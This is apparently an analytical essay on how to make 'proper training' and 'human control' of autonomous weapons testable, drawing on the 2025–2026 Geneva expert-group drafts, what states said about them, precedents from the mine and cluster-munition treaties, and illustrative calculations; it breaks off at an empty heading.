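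Evidence from medicine shows that a set number of training hours guarantees little. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but the experimenters had planted serious errors in the advice that a randomly chosen half would see. Those doctors reasoned significantly worse than the others, NEJM Clinician reports. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but all 44 doctors would have met a rule requiring 20 hours of AI training.

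None of these experiments assigned soldiers at random to different courses and tested them months later on the weapon they operate. A drafter of the phrase "properly trained" would most like to see such a trial, and an army could run one fairly cheaply, since it already has the soldiers, the courses and the simulators.

### Skill that fades

Operators who pass a good test may later lose their skill. When a machine identifies targets, its supervisors make fewer identifications themselves and lose practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how people can come to substitute a machine's answer for their own search and analysis, and put less effort into thinking of an alternative. Hawley reports that operators who are out of the loop are slower to notice an abnormal situation and to take control. He cites pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls and lose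 basic proficiency.

The Army general who asked for Hawley's review in 2004 described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Time on duty is therefore a poor measure of practice, because an operator might have spent a thousand hours at the console but only one minute handling an emergency.

How often operators need a new test depends on how fast they forget. Suppose an operator catches 90% of the machine's errors just after training, and that this share shrinks by 5% each month without practice. After t months it is 0.9 × 0.95^t, which falls below 80% after about ten weeks and reaches 49% after a year. An annual certificate would cover someone who, by the end of the year, missed about half the errors. If the monthly loss were only 1%, the share would still be about 80% after a year, and an annual certificate would be about right. So an army has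 to measure the rate of forgetting before it can choose the interval, and that rate probably differs between weapons.

Simulators can supply practice, but Hawley doubts that they fully solve the problem. The operator's skill matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to train for, partly because somebody has to imagine them first. Crews who repeat the same few scenarios may just learn another rote drill. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases that stretch the crew's understanding of how the system produces its outputs. This training takes longer and produces fewer certified operators per year.

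### New software, old training

A software update can make operators' training out of date. On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. According to the Navy's review, quoted in Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators who are proficient with the old equipment. Experience with the previous system could even be a handicap for those sailors, because their habits came from controls that no longer worked the same way.

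An update can cause this problem even when it makes the machine more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that the old software gets 20 of 1,000 test scenes wrong, mostly tractors in dust, and trained operators catch 80% of those errors, so four get through. The new software gets only 15 wrong, but these are ambulances in rain. Operators have never seen it make that mistake and catch only 30%, so ten or eleven errors get through, more than twice as many as before.

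Developers could test for this by running the old and new versions on the same scenes and listing every scene on which they disagree. Trainers would then know which new mistakes to show the crews. But the list would cover only recorded scenes, and thorough checks with real crews are slow. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that a user test of one new version of Patriot's software ran from May 2012 to January 2013. A developer who releases new software every month would be eight versions ahead by the end of such a test.

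### What should trigger retraining, and who should certify it

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to establish training for each system, but "establish" describes something that happens once. A testable rule would also say when an operator's qualification expires. Three triggers would cover most of the problems above. A qualification could lapse after a fixed period, based on measurements of how quickly operators forget their training. It could lapse when an update changes the machine's output in more than a stated share of the test scenes, or in any scene that involves a protected object such as an ambulance. It could also lapse when a unit moves to a place or faces an enemy that the training did not cover. The last trigger is the hardest to define, because somebody has to judge whether one town is like another.

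Each trigger has drawbacks. Retraining takes crews off duty, and an army at war may not be able to spare them. Delaying an update until the crews are ready could also leave them using software with a known fault. A sensible rule might let a commander put an urgent update into service at once but require semi-automatic mode until the crew has practised with it, if the threat leaves enough time for a person to authorise each launch. A mass missile attack may not leave enough time, and Hawley warned that crews who interfere too much could then be overwhelmed.

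Who certifies operators matters as much as the pass mark. A unit commander knows the operators best but needs to fill the duty roster, and that pressure helped to produce the Patriot certificates of 2003. The manufacturer has the best knowledge of the software, but also a commercial interest in continuing to sell it. An examiner from outside the unit who could bar people from operating the weapon would have less reason to be lenient. Because crews can learn to pass a fixed exam, the examiner would also need test cases they had not seen, including some in which the machine is wrong.

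A single pass mark would not suit every weapon, and neither would a single time limit. But a treaty could keep "properly trained" as the general rule if it required each state to set and record a pass mark for each weapon, much as an aviation authority does for each type of airliner.

### The comparison with airlines

Airlines have largely replaced "properly trained" with pass marks. A pilot needs a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large airliner, and takes regular checks in a simulator. Examiners simulate engine failures and other emergencies, and mark the pilot's flying against set tolerances for height, heading and speed. Even a pilot with thousands of flying hours can fail, and one who does may not carry passengers until they pass.

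This system works well for flying, but it has not eliminated automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down on the warning alone. A written exam would not have revealed the problem, because the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

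The comparison with weapons is weak in three ways. An examiner can mark a pilot's response to an engine fire right or wrong because the examiner knows whether the engine is on fire. It may be impossible to establish, even afterwards, whether a man on a roof was a fighter or a civilian, and then an examiner can't mark the operator's answer. An enemy would also study the operators' training manual and look for a failure it leaves out, a problem pilots don't face with engines. Finally, a civil regulator outside the airline sets the standard for pilots, whereas armed forces generally certify their own crews.

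If a pilot fails a check, the airline can find another pilot or cancel the flight. But a battery that expects a missile attack that night may have nobody else to put at the console, leaving its commander to choose between an operator who has failed the test and no defence.

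## How states and designers read the same words differently

Suppose two engineering teams each build a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Both work to the December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft that the chair of the Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) kept revising between rounds of talks. The text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects.

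In this illustrative example, Team A's munition sends a picture of each target to an operator and attacks only if the operator approves. Team B's munition attacks without anyone approving the target, within a mission plan that a commander signed several hours earlier. The weapons are otherwise the same. Both teams send out five munitions at a time to look for rocket launchers in a square of countryside ten kilometres across, and each munition flies for up to three hours.

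The draft covers any weapon that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That would include Team A's weapon, despite its approval step, because the step is a software lock that a commander could switch off. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the record in September 2026 that what matters is what a system is capable of doing.

| What the December draft asks for | Team A's evidence | Team B's evidence |
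|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | The operator considers each strike | A lawyer and the commander considered the plan |
| Users can adequately anticipate the effects | The operator sees the target and the people near it | The commander has test results and a survey of the area |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Launchers only, three hours, 100 square kilometres, five strikes | The same |
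| The system can't significantly change the mission by itself | Only the operator can change it | The software locks the plan at launch |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction | The operator can call the munition off | The munition destroys itself after three hours |

Both teams could certify compliance under an ordinary reading of the words. The "and/or" in the last row allows Team B to leave out the radio link, so its commander could not stop an attack after launch.

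The teams also mean different things by "anticipating effects". Suppose tests show that one strike in 50 hits the wrong object. Before launch, Team B's commander can anticipate up to five strikes and about a 10% chance that at least one will hit the wrong object (1 − 0.98^5). Team A's operator has a picture of one truck and whoever is standing beside it. Both the mission forecast and the judgement about the truck anticipate effects, and the word "adequately" doesn't specify which is required.

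The answer may depend on what counts as one attack. Article 36 (2016) warned that human judgement over individual attacks could become meaningless if people interpreted "an attack" more and more broadly. Team B's commander has judged the attack if five strikes over three hours count as one, but has not judged any of them individually if they count as five.

Suppose that, an hour into the mission, families fleeing a nearby village enter the square with farm trailers that look like launchers from above. Team A's operator may notice the children and refuse to approve the strike. Team B's munitions will attack if the trailers match the target profile, and the error rate from the tests no longer applies because few test scenes included trailers. If the enemy instead jams the radio link, Team A's munitions circle until they run out of fuel while the launchers keep firing at a town. Requiring an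 operator to approve each strike therefore isn't always safer, especially if the operator approves everything. But the two weapons are very different, and a government that knew only that its supplier had met the clause would not know which one it had bought.

### From December to September

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three later documents: a draft final report on 7 July 2026, a revision on 3 September, and the final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus at a meeting dated 4 September that ran into the early hours of the next day.

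| Version | The human role | Predictability and related terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None |
| July 2026 | "Human judgement and control", not necessarily constant or direct | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| 3 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | "Adequately" reliable, predictable and traceable, but not explainable |
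| Final report | "Control and human judgment" | None |

The paragraph numbers also changed. The list of practical measures for exercising control was in paragraph 38 on 1 September, paragraph 37 on 3 September and apparently paragraph 36 a day later, so anyone checking a government's statement needs to know its date.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep the detail in its measures. But when the last session opened on 31 August, several governments still disliked the phrase "human judgement and control", and the chair suggested reversing its order. Israel thought that the original, as a single concept, could lead readers to assume that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain supported the change because armed forces control weapons in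 many ways, only some of which are human mechanisms. On the British view, the software that keeps Team B's munitions inside their square would probably count as a measure of control.

Pakistan objected that only people can set the area, the duration and the target profile, and thought that removing "human" from in front of "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Belgium reminded the group that even "human judgement and control" had been a concession, since it and many others had started from "meaningful human control". The chair partly addressed this concern by adding that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Greece accepted the new wording for that reason.

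Besides changing the word order, the final report no longer refers to design and development or to ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch. For the two teams, the omission of design and development matters most, because the December draft had said that states must take its rules into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it.

Human Rights Watch also says that the final report narrowed the relevant law from all international law to IHL alone. But the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair described the report as requiring compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. That may be broader than IHL. When the United States proposed similar wording on 1 September, Norway took it to include human rights law, as far as that applies in war.

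### Ten governments on the same paragraphs

Governments argued about the human role at length on 1 September. The main record is an unofficial speech-recognition transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Türkiye stated its reading on 4 September, and Russia gave its view at a preparatory meeting the following week.

| State | How and when people exercise control | The listed measures |
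|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Constant control contradicts autonomy and is impossible in air defence | Not addressed on 1 September |
| Israel | Through design, planning and activation, without continuous supervision | Examples to use where appropriate |
| Türkiye | No constant direct control in every phase | "Must" adds nothing to a state's existing obligations |
| Norway | Directly or indirectly, with reassessment when circumstances change | Content with wording that is neither mandatory nor optional |
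| Pakistan | Directly or indirectly, but people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement | Preferably mandatory, and at least not optional |
| Canada | Directly or indirectly, before or during the attack | Not cumulative obligations |
| United Kingdom | Through measures applied to people, systems and surroundings | Context decides how to apply them |
| United States | Directly or indirectly, including by measures taken before use | Three always necessary, others where feasible |
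| Russia | Human control matters, but each state should decide its form | For each state to decide |
| China | Human control is central but need not be constant | Different battles call for different measures |

Hardly any of these governments want constant direct control, but they differ over whether a decision before launch can be enough. Some also disagreed about what the proposed sentences meant. The chair's wording allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation was enough, and objected that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess the attack later. Israel thought the same words could require a human determination for each use of the weapon, which it said contradicted allowing indirect control.

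Ireland's alternative had a similar reception. It proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore and Finland thought this implied continuous human control. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to. Norway read the proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment.

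Pakistan drew a useful distinction for designers between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. A careful commander can still be unable to act if the engineers gave the weapon no way to receive an order. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the chair's sentence with a good-faith forecast even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards, and Team B's state could do this.

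The United States acknowledged the concern that a long time could pass between a human judgement and its effects. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. But a design team that left the radio link out of its munitions could truthfully say that cancelling isn't feasible. To close this loophole, a designer would need to know whether feasibility depends on the weapon as built or on the weapons the state could have built.

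Critics outside this group of ten wanted a stricter reading. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before, because they have to weigh civilian harm in surroundings that change quickly. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole, although it accepted the practical difficulties. Team B would fail under either view but could pass under Israel's or Canada's. It might also pass under Norway's if the weapon were used over empty desert, but fail if it were used over a village.

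Whether the measures are required matters as much as what they contain. The ICRC argued that every measure is necessary for an autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. It pointed out that the list was already general and set no maximum area or running time. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make the safeguards optional.

The United States took a middle position. It considered three measures always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility would affect how thorough these measures were, but not whether they were taken. On one point it asked for stronger wording than the ICRC had defended, because it thought the law requires people to limit a weapon's effects as necessary, not just to be able to. It also objected to asking for deactivation "in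 a timely manner", arguing that IHL sets no abstract time limits on operating weapons. Team B would meet all three American requirements if its lawyer and commander had done their work properly before launch.

China complained that "responsible", in the phrase about the chain of command, was subjective and that states could have no uniform standard for it. One could say much the same about "feasible", "timely" and "adequately", but each of these words had defenders.

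### Exchanging one qualifier for another

The December draft asked states to prevent a system from "significantly" modifying its mission by itself, and to review modifications that had a "significant" impact. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted "significant" removed from the review requirement because it invited permissive interpretations. By September the drafts used "substantial" and "substantially" instead. On 2 September, according to a United Nations transcript, Britain said that materiality was a more familiar test in legal reviews. The next day the chair introduced a draft that used "material" throughout, explaining that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, according to that morning's transcript.

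"Material" is probably an improvement on "substantial". "Substantial" suggests the size of a change, whereas lawyers and auditors often call a fact material if it could alter a decision. By that definition, even a small change to the code is material if it might have changed the reviewer's verdict. But the word still sets no threshold, so reviewers can disagree. If an update changes a weapon's output in three of 1,000 test scenes, one reviewer might find the change immaterial because the overall accuracy is the same, while another might find it material because all three scenes contain ambulances.

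Several states, among them Australia, Singapore, Japan and Britain, wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the four terms on predictability. The revised draft put "adequately" before "reliable", but Türkiye then asked for a qualifier before "predictable" as well, because nobody can guarantee how a complex system, or a human operator, will behave. Pakistan was willing to consider any qualifier if the terms stayed. The United States preferred to delete the subparagraph, and Israel agreed, saying that it was unclear what precise standards the terms established. These exchanges are in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 3 September.

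A delegate from Nottingham University had made nearly the same complaint as Israel, asking what "adequately reliable" meant, but proposed defining the terms. Reliability would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly, and predictability the ability to anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Testers can measure that probability, so the definition of reliability would have made a testable requirement possible once states chose a threshold. But all four terms disappeared from the final report. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

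The loss may be smaller than it looks. A delegate from Utrecht University had argued that anyone who must anticipate a weapon's effects already needs it to be predictable, and that testing and bias measures cover much of what reliability means. Traceability was the least well covered elsewhere. Britain said engineers use the word to mean being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, and Utrecht suggested that states keep operational logs. If Team B's munition hit a trailer and left no log, investigators might never learn whether the software had misidentified the trailer or the plan had allowed the strike.

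At least one qualifier had no purpose. On the same afternoon, delegates discussed whether states should reduce bias in their systems "as feasible" or "as much as possible". Norway noted that the sentence already said only "should". The United States then proposed using neither phrase, Britain agreed, and the chair dropped the qualifier.

The review conference in November 2026 left the larger disagreements open. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group's new two-year mandate includes recommending whether the instrument should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation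 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains.

### The case for open wording

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, analysed the choice between them in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts or officials decide much of what a standard requires when they apply it to a case afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write but less to apply.

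In a simple version of this argument, a precise rule is worth writing if the work it saves in use exceeds the extra work of writing it. Suppose that agreeing on a rule takes 2,000 more days of expert work than agreeing on a standard, and saves half a day each time somebody applies it. The rule would need 4,000 uses to make up for the extra work. A state that reviews ten autonomous weapons a year would take 400 years to reach that number. An army that strikes a thousand targets a day, as American forces did on the first day in Iran, would take four days. So a standard may suit the rare decision to approve a new weapon, while rules may suit the frequent decisions to use it.

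But this calculation treats all uses as alike. Different weapons and surroundings may need different rules, and each extra rule takes more work to write. The United Arab Emirates told the group that no single model of human control could apply in all circumstances. Cameroon praised the draft for combining clear obligations with enough flexibility for different systems and operations. A limit based on the sensors of 2026 could also be out of date before enough states had ratified the treaty.

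Another weakness of precise rules is that people tend to do only what the rule requires. If a treaty required ten minutes of observation before an attack, a commander who could easily watch for an hour might stop after ten minutes. A duty to do everything feasible would require more observation from that commander, and less from one who had only two minutes.

IHL has used terms like these for decades. The American delegation defended "feasible" by arguing that the word is already central to the rule of precautions and to the CCW's own protocols. The protocol on mines defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but armies train officers to apply it, and lawyers can compare one officer's conduct with what others did in similar situations.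 Ukraine pointed to the reasonable military commander standard, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed in its judgments.

Open wording also makes agreement possible, because each side can read it in its own way. Diplomats call the deliberate use of such wording constructive ambiguity. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any of the 128 parties can block a numerical limit it dislikes. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposed limit, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 28% (0.99^128). States don't decide independently, since they follow allies and trade concessions, but a single determined opponent can still block agreement. Norway described the September draft as a razor-thin landing zone, and several delegations that disliked parts of it accepted it because they expected to improve the wording later.

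The agreement was useful even without numbers. Governments that oppose a treaty, including Russia and the United States, joined the consensus on a report that affirms the need for control and human judgement. If one of them deployed a weapon that nobody controlled in any sense, the others could hold it to that wording. In defending this approach, Ukraine said that leaving terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states must choose it knowing the risk that some might use the missing definition to act against the letter and spirit of the law.

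### A standard with nobody to fill it

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof notes that imprecise wording can win broad support and adapt to new technology, but that states could read it very differently. One state might require a person to approve each action, another might want an operator who can veto what the weapon does, and a third might accept the original programming as enough control. The first and third states might well buy weapons from different design teams while following the same rule.

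Crootof's remedy was an interpretive floor. States could read "meaningful human control" in different ways, but no reading should conflict with distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. This would rule out sending Team B's munitions over a crowded market based on an old survey. It would also count against a strict reading that forced a commander to use a less accurate weapon just because a person was steering it.

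Crootof's minimum, compliance with IHL, does not settle the choice between the two teams over thinly populated countryside, because both might comply. States also disagree about whether the words require anything more. Australia said that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a distinct legal obligation, and Israel took a similar view. On that reading, a state that complies with IHL has done all that the words require. Belgium and Ireland wanted to avoid paragraphs that merely restated IHL. If Australia and Israel are right about the law, the new words are useful mainly as a guide to applying existing IHL, which makes their lack of detail harder to excuse.

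Kaplow's comparison depends on somebody eventually deciding what the standard requires. In negligence law, courts have done this for "reasonable care" in a huge number of published cases, which a company can consult before it designs a ladder or a car. No court regularly does the same for weapons. The Yugoslavia tribunal judged people for particular attacks years afterwards and had no reason to specify how an engineer should build a data link. Many legal reviews of weapons are secret, so states learn very little from each other's decisions.

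Scholars noticed the gap before the final drafts. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) identified two problems in specifying what meaningful human control requires: how to secure a proper quality of human involvement through training and design, and which powers over the weapon to reserve for people. They considered the second more crucial, and quoted Estonia and Finland on the final interaction between a human and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. For Team A's weapon, that interaction is an approval a few seconds before the strike, while for Team B's it is the launch, or perhaps a signature from that morning.

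A designer can't wait for a court, because somebody at Team B has to enter a number of hours into the software before the first test flight, and from then on the weapon follows a rule. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a briefing that UNODA lists, described procurement as the stage at which people specify how humans and machines will interact. So a treaty that contains only a standard leaves the rules to procurement offices and suppliers, who write different ones in different countries and usually don't publish them.

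Russia accepts such differences because it wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States told an earlier meeting that states interpret human control and related terms differently, and that treating judgement and control as one standard leaves more room for different readings. It wanted the group to spell out the existing law and specific measures instead. This is a good argument for detail, though the measures the United States later proposed relied heavily on the word "feasible".

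Shared practice could partly replace a court. The December draft encouraged states to exchange experience of legal reviews voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Britain told the group in September that this exchange was the particular value of the paragraph on reviews, because it could build international confidence in the standards reviewers apply. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also held four workshops during that session where delegates could work through battlefield scenarios and the legal questions they raised.

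States could take this further without revealing a real weapon. They could give the review offices of ten countries Team A's and Team B's designs and the same 20 scenarios, then publish how many offices would approve each design in each scenario (the numbers are illustrative). If nearly all the offices approved Team B's munition over open desert and rejected it over a refugee camp, "adequately" would have a fairly settled meaning in those two settings. If they split five to five on using it over a village with one road, drafters would know that reviewers need more precise wording than "adequately" for that scenario.

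## Replacing judgement words with fixed limits

Drafters can make a treaty more precise by replacing "adequately" with a number. States did this for a weapon that acts without an operator as early as 1907, when a Hague convention banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. In September 2026, Ukraine told the Geneva expert group that the draft's list of control measures had parallels going back to the 1907 Hague conventions, according to a United Nations transcript.

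### What the mine and cluster-munition treaties count

The technical annex to the CCW's 1996 Amended Protocol II sets several numerical limits. Because deminers struggle to find plastic mines, it requires every anti-personnel mine made after 1 January 1997 to give a detector the same signal as "8 grammes or more of iron in a single coherent mass". A manufacturer can comply by adding a steel washer, and an inspector can check the result in minutes with a metal detector and a reference piece of iron.

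The annex also limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may stay dangerous. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, a backup that fails 1% of the time meets this limit, because 10% × 1% = 0.1%. If they share a part, both fail when it breaks, and the multiplication no longer holds. Checking the one-in-1,000 limit takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is far more work than checking the iron.

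The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, or bomblets. It exempts a weapon that meets all five of these criteria:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

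An inspector can check most of these criteria by opening the weapon and weighing its parts. The exempt weapons include the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that each search the ground below for a vehicle and fire at it. No operator picks the vehicle, so the states that wrote the criteria had already set numerical conditions for something very close to an autonomous weapon.

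None of the five criteria is a failure rate. Some governments had wanted to exempt any bomblet that failed no more than 1% of the time, but evidence from Lebanon had made that exemption hard to defend.

### The M85 in Lebanon

The M85 was a bomblet made by Israel Military Industries, and one common type of artillery shell held 49 of them. In flight, a ribbon on the bomblet unscrewed a safety device, which armed the fuze. The fuze was supposed to set off the charge on impact. If that failed, a slow-burning backup was supposed to destroy the bomblet shortly afterwards. Based on trials, the manufacturer and the armies that bought the M85 put its failure rate at about 1% or less.

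Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. In *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), the bomb disposal specialist Colin King, with Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, compared the number of unexploded M85s that clearance teams found at strike sites with the number the shells would have scattered there. They found a failure rate of about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the true rate were 1% and bomblets failed independently, about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds out of 49. Bomblets from the same shell share its speed, angle and landing ground, so a single bad shell would prove little, but a high rate across many sites is much harder to dismiss. The measured rate has weaknesses, because researchers had to estimate how many shells had landed, and missing some would make it too high. Residents and soldiers had probably removed some duds before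 the teams arrived, which would make it too low.

Britain fired roughly 2,100 shells containing about 103,000 M85 bomblets around Basra in 2003. A 1% failure rate would have left about 1,000 duds, and a 10% rate about 10,000. In March 2007 the British government withdrew its older cluster munitions but kept the M85 because it had a self-destruct mechanism. It gave up the M85 in May 2008, during the final negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Israel maintained that its use of cluster munitions in Lebanon had been lawful, which is a separate question from their failure rate.

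The backup could not work on a bomblet that had never armed, because both mechanisms depended on the same arming step. A deminer counts every unexploded bomblet as a failure, while a manufacturer may count only those that armed and then failed, on the reasonable ground that an unarmed bomblet is less likely to explode when touched. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 bomblets never arm and that nine of the other 950 fail. The manufacturer can report a failure rate of 0.9%, while the deminer has to clear 59 unexploded bomblets, or 5.9% of the total.

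### The American 1% policy

The United States, which has not joined the convention, set a limit on the failure rate. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which, after 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". This standard is better than a test on flat, hard ground, but someone still has to list the environments. The policy counted only failures "after arming", so it excluded bomblets that never armed.

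The Pentagon regarded the American CBU-105 as meeting the standard. The weapon has ten canisters that each release four sensor-guided warheads. Saudi Arabia bought it, and after strikes in Yemen in 2015, Human Rights Watch found canisters on the ground with unexploded warheads still attached.

The Pentagon abandoned the deadline in November 2017, about a year before it was due to take effect. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan's new policy let commanders keep using the old stocks until better weapons replaced them. In July 2023 the United States began sending artillery-fired cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Pentagon put their failure rate at no more than 2.35%, but Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a rate above 1%, so President Biden had to waive the restriction.

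The numerical limit did not stop the transfer, but it made the departure from the rule visible. Anyone could see that 2.35 was more than 1, and the president had to take responsibility for the exception. If Congress had required "adequately reliable" bomblets, officials could have declared these adequate and sent them without a waiver.

### Limits on an autonomous weapon

States could put numbers on the measures in the Geneva drafts. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS covers target types, duration, area, number of engagements and deactivation, but the ICRC said in September that such measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", according to the United Nations transcript.

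The table shows what such rules might look like with numbers (all of them illustrative).

| Limit | Possible rule | How to test it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Military radars only | Show the weapon radars and similar objects | A civilian radar sends a similar signal |
| Area | 20 square kilometres | Enter a larger area, then jam the navigation in flight | A weapon that has lost its position flies outside the area |
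| Duration | One hour | Let the clock run out during an attack | The commander launches another weapon at once |
| Engagements | Five, then a new human authorisation | Offer a sixth target | The commander renews the authorisation without looking |
| Deactivation | No more than one in 1,000 still able to attack ten minutes after the mission ends | Thousands of trials | The timer and the radio share a battery, and it fails |

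Part of each test needs only one attempt. For example, the weapon fails if its software accepts an area of 21 square kilometres. But whether a munition stays inside its area when the enemy jams satellite navigation is a matter of performance, like the M85's failure rate, so testing it takes many trials in realistic conditions. The last row shows the same weakness as the M85, a backup that depends on the same part as the main mechanism.

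The effects of these limits multiply. If vehicles resembling the target enter each square kilometre at a rate of r an hour, and the weapon searches A square kilometres for T hours and wrongly attacks a share e of them, the expected number of wrong strikes is r × e × A × T. With illustrative values of r = 0.2 and e = 5%, a search of 100 square kilometres for three hours would produce three wrong strikes on average, and a search of 20 square kilometres for one hour would produce 0.2.

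### The dispute over the number of engagements

On 1 September 2026 the chair of the expert group proposed removing the number of engagements from the list. Denmark welcomed the deletion. Nigeria called the item a concrete and important safeguard, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored, with the ICRC's support. Norway accepted that the "scale" of an operation already covers the number of engagements but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It described a cap on engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" as a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also included the number of engagements among the restrictions that states should keep.

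Norway's argument is better, because a cap on engagements protects people when the commander's assumptions are wrong. In the example above, if families fleeing a battle increase the traffic tenfold, the larger search would produce 30 wrong strikes instead of three, with no change in its area or duration. A cap of five would stop the weapon after five attacks of any kind. For a munition that destroys itself in its only attack, the number launched already sets the cap. An explicit cap matters much more for a gun with a full magazine or a drone that carries 40 small bombs.

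China wanted to keep only the types of target in this part of the list. It found the references to scale, duration and area "quite limiting" because different battles require different ways of complying with the law.

### Targets that are military by nature

The ICRC's main proposal on targets, made in its August 2026 working paper, sets a limit without using a number. It would restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Under Additional Protocol I, an object can also be a military objective because of its location, purpose or use. A bridge may become a target because of where it stands, a ferry because an army intends to carry troops on it, and a school because soldiers are sleeping there.

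This is because the other three can change after launch. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank seldom changes in this way, so old information about what it is remains more reliable. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction, although the December text refers only to "military objects", which could also include the bus while the soldiers are on board.

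The restriction would make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. Many armed groups mount guns and rockets on ordinary pickup trucks, and this rule might prevent an autonomous weapon from attacking such a truck even while the truck was firing. A person could still attack it with another weapon. The restriction also wouldn't prevent recognition mistakes. In the earlier example of two design teams, Team B's munitions would attack civilian farm trailers because the trailers looked like rocket launchers, which are military by nature.

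The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people or whose target profile represents people. States used almost the same words in 1997 to define the anti-personnel mines they were banning. A tester could walk volunteers past the sensor of an unarmed weapon and see whether it responds. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. A News reports that the ICRC repeated its call for this ban after the review conference in November.

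Limiting a weapon to one type of target does not make it less autonomous. In September the chair stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people specify only a class, such as rocket launchers, and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon still meets the definition, according to a United Nations transcript.

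### If-then rules

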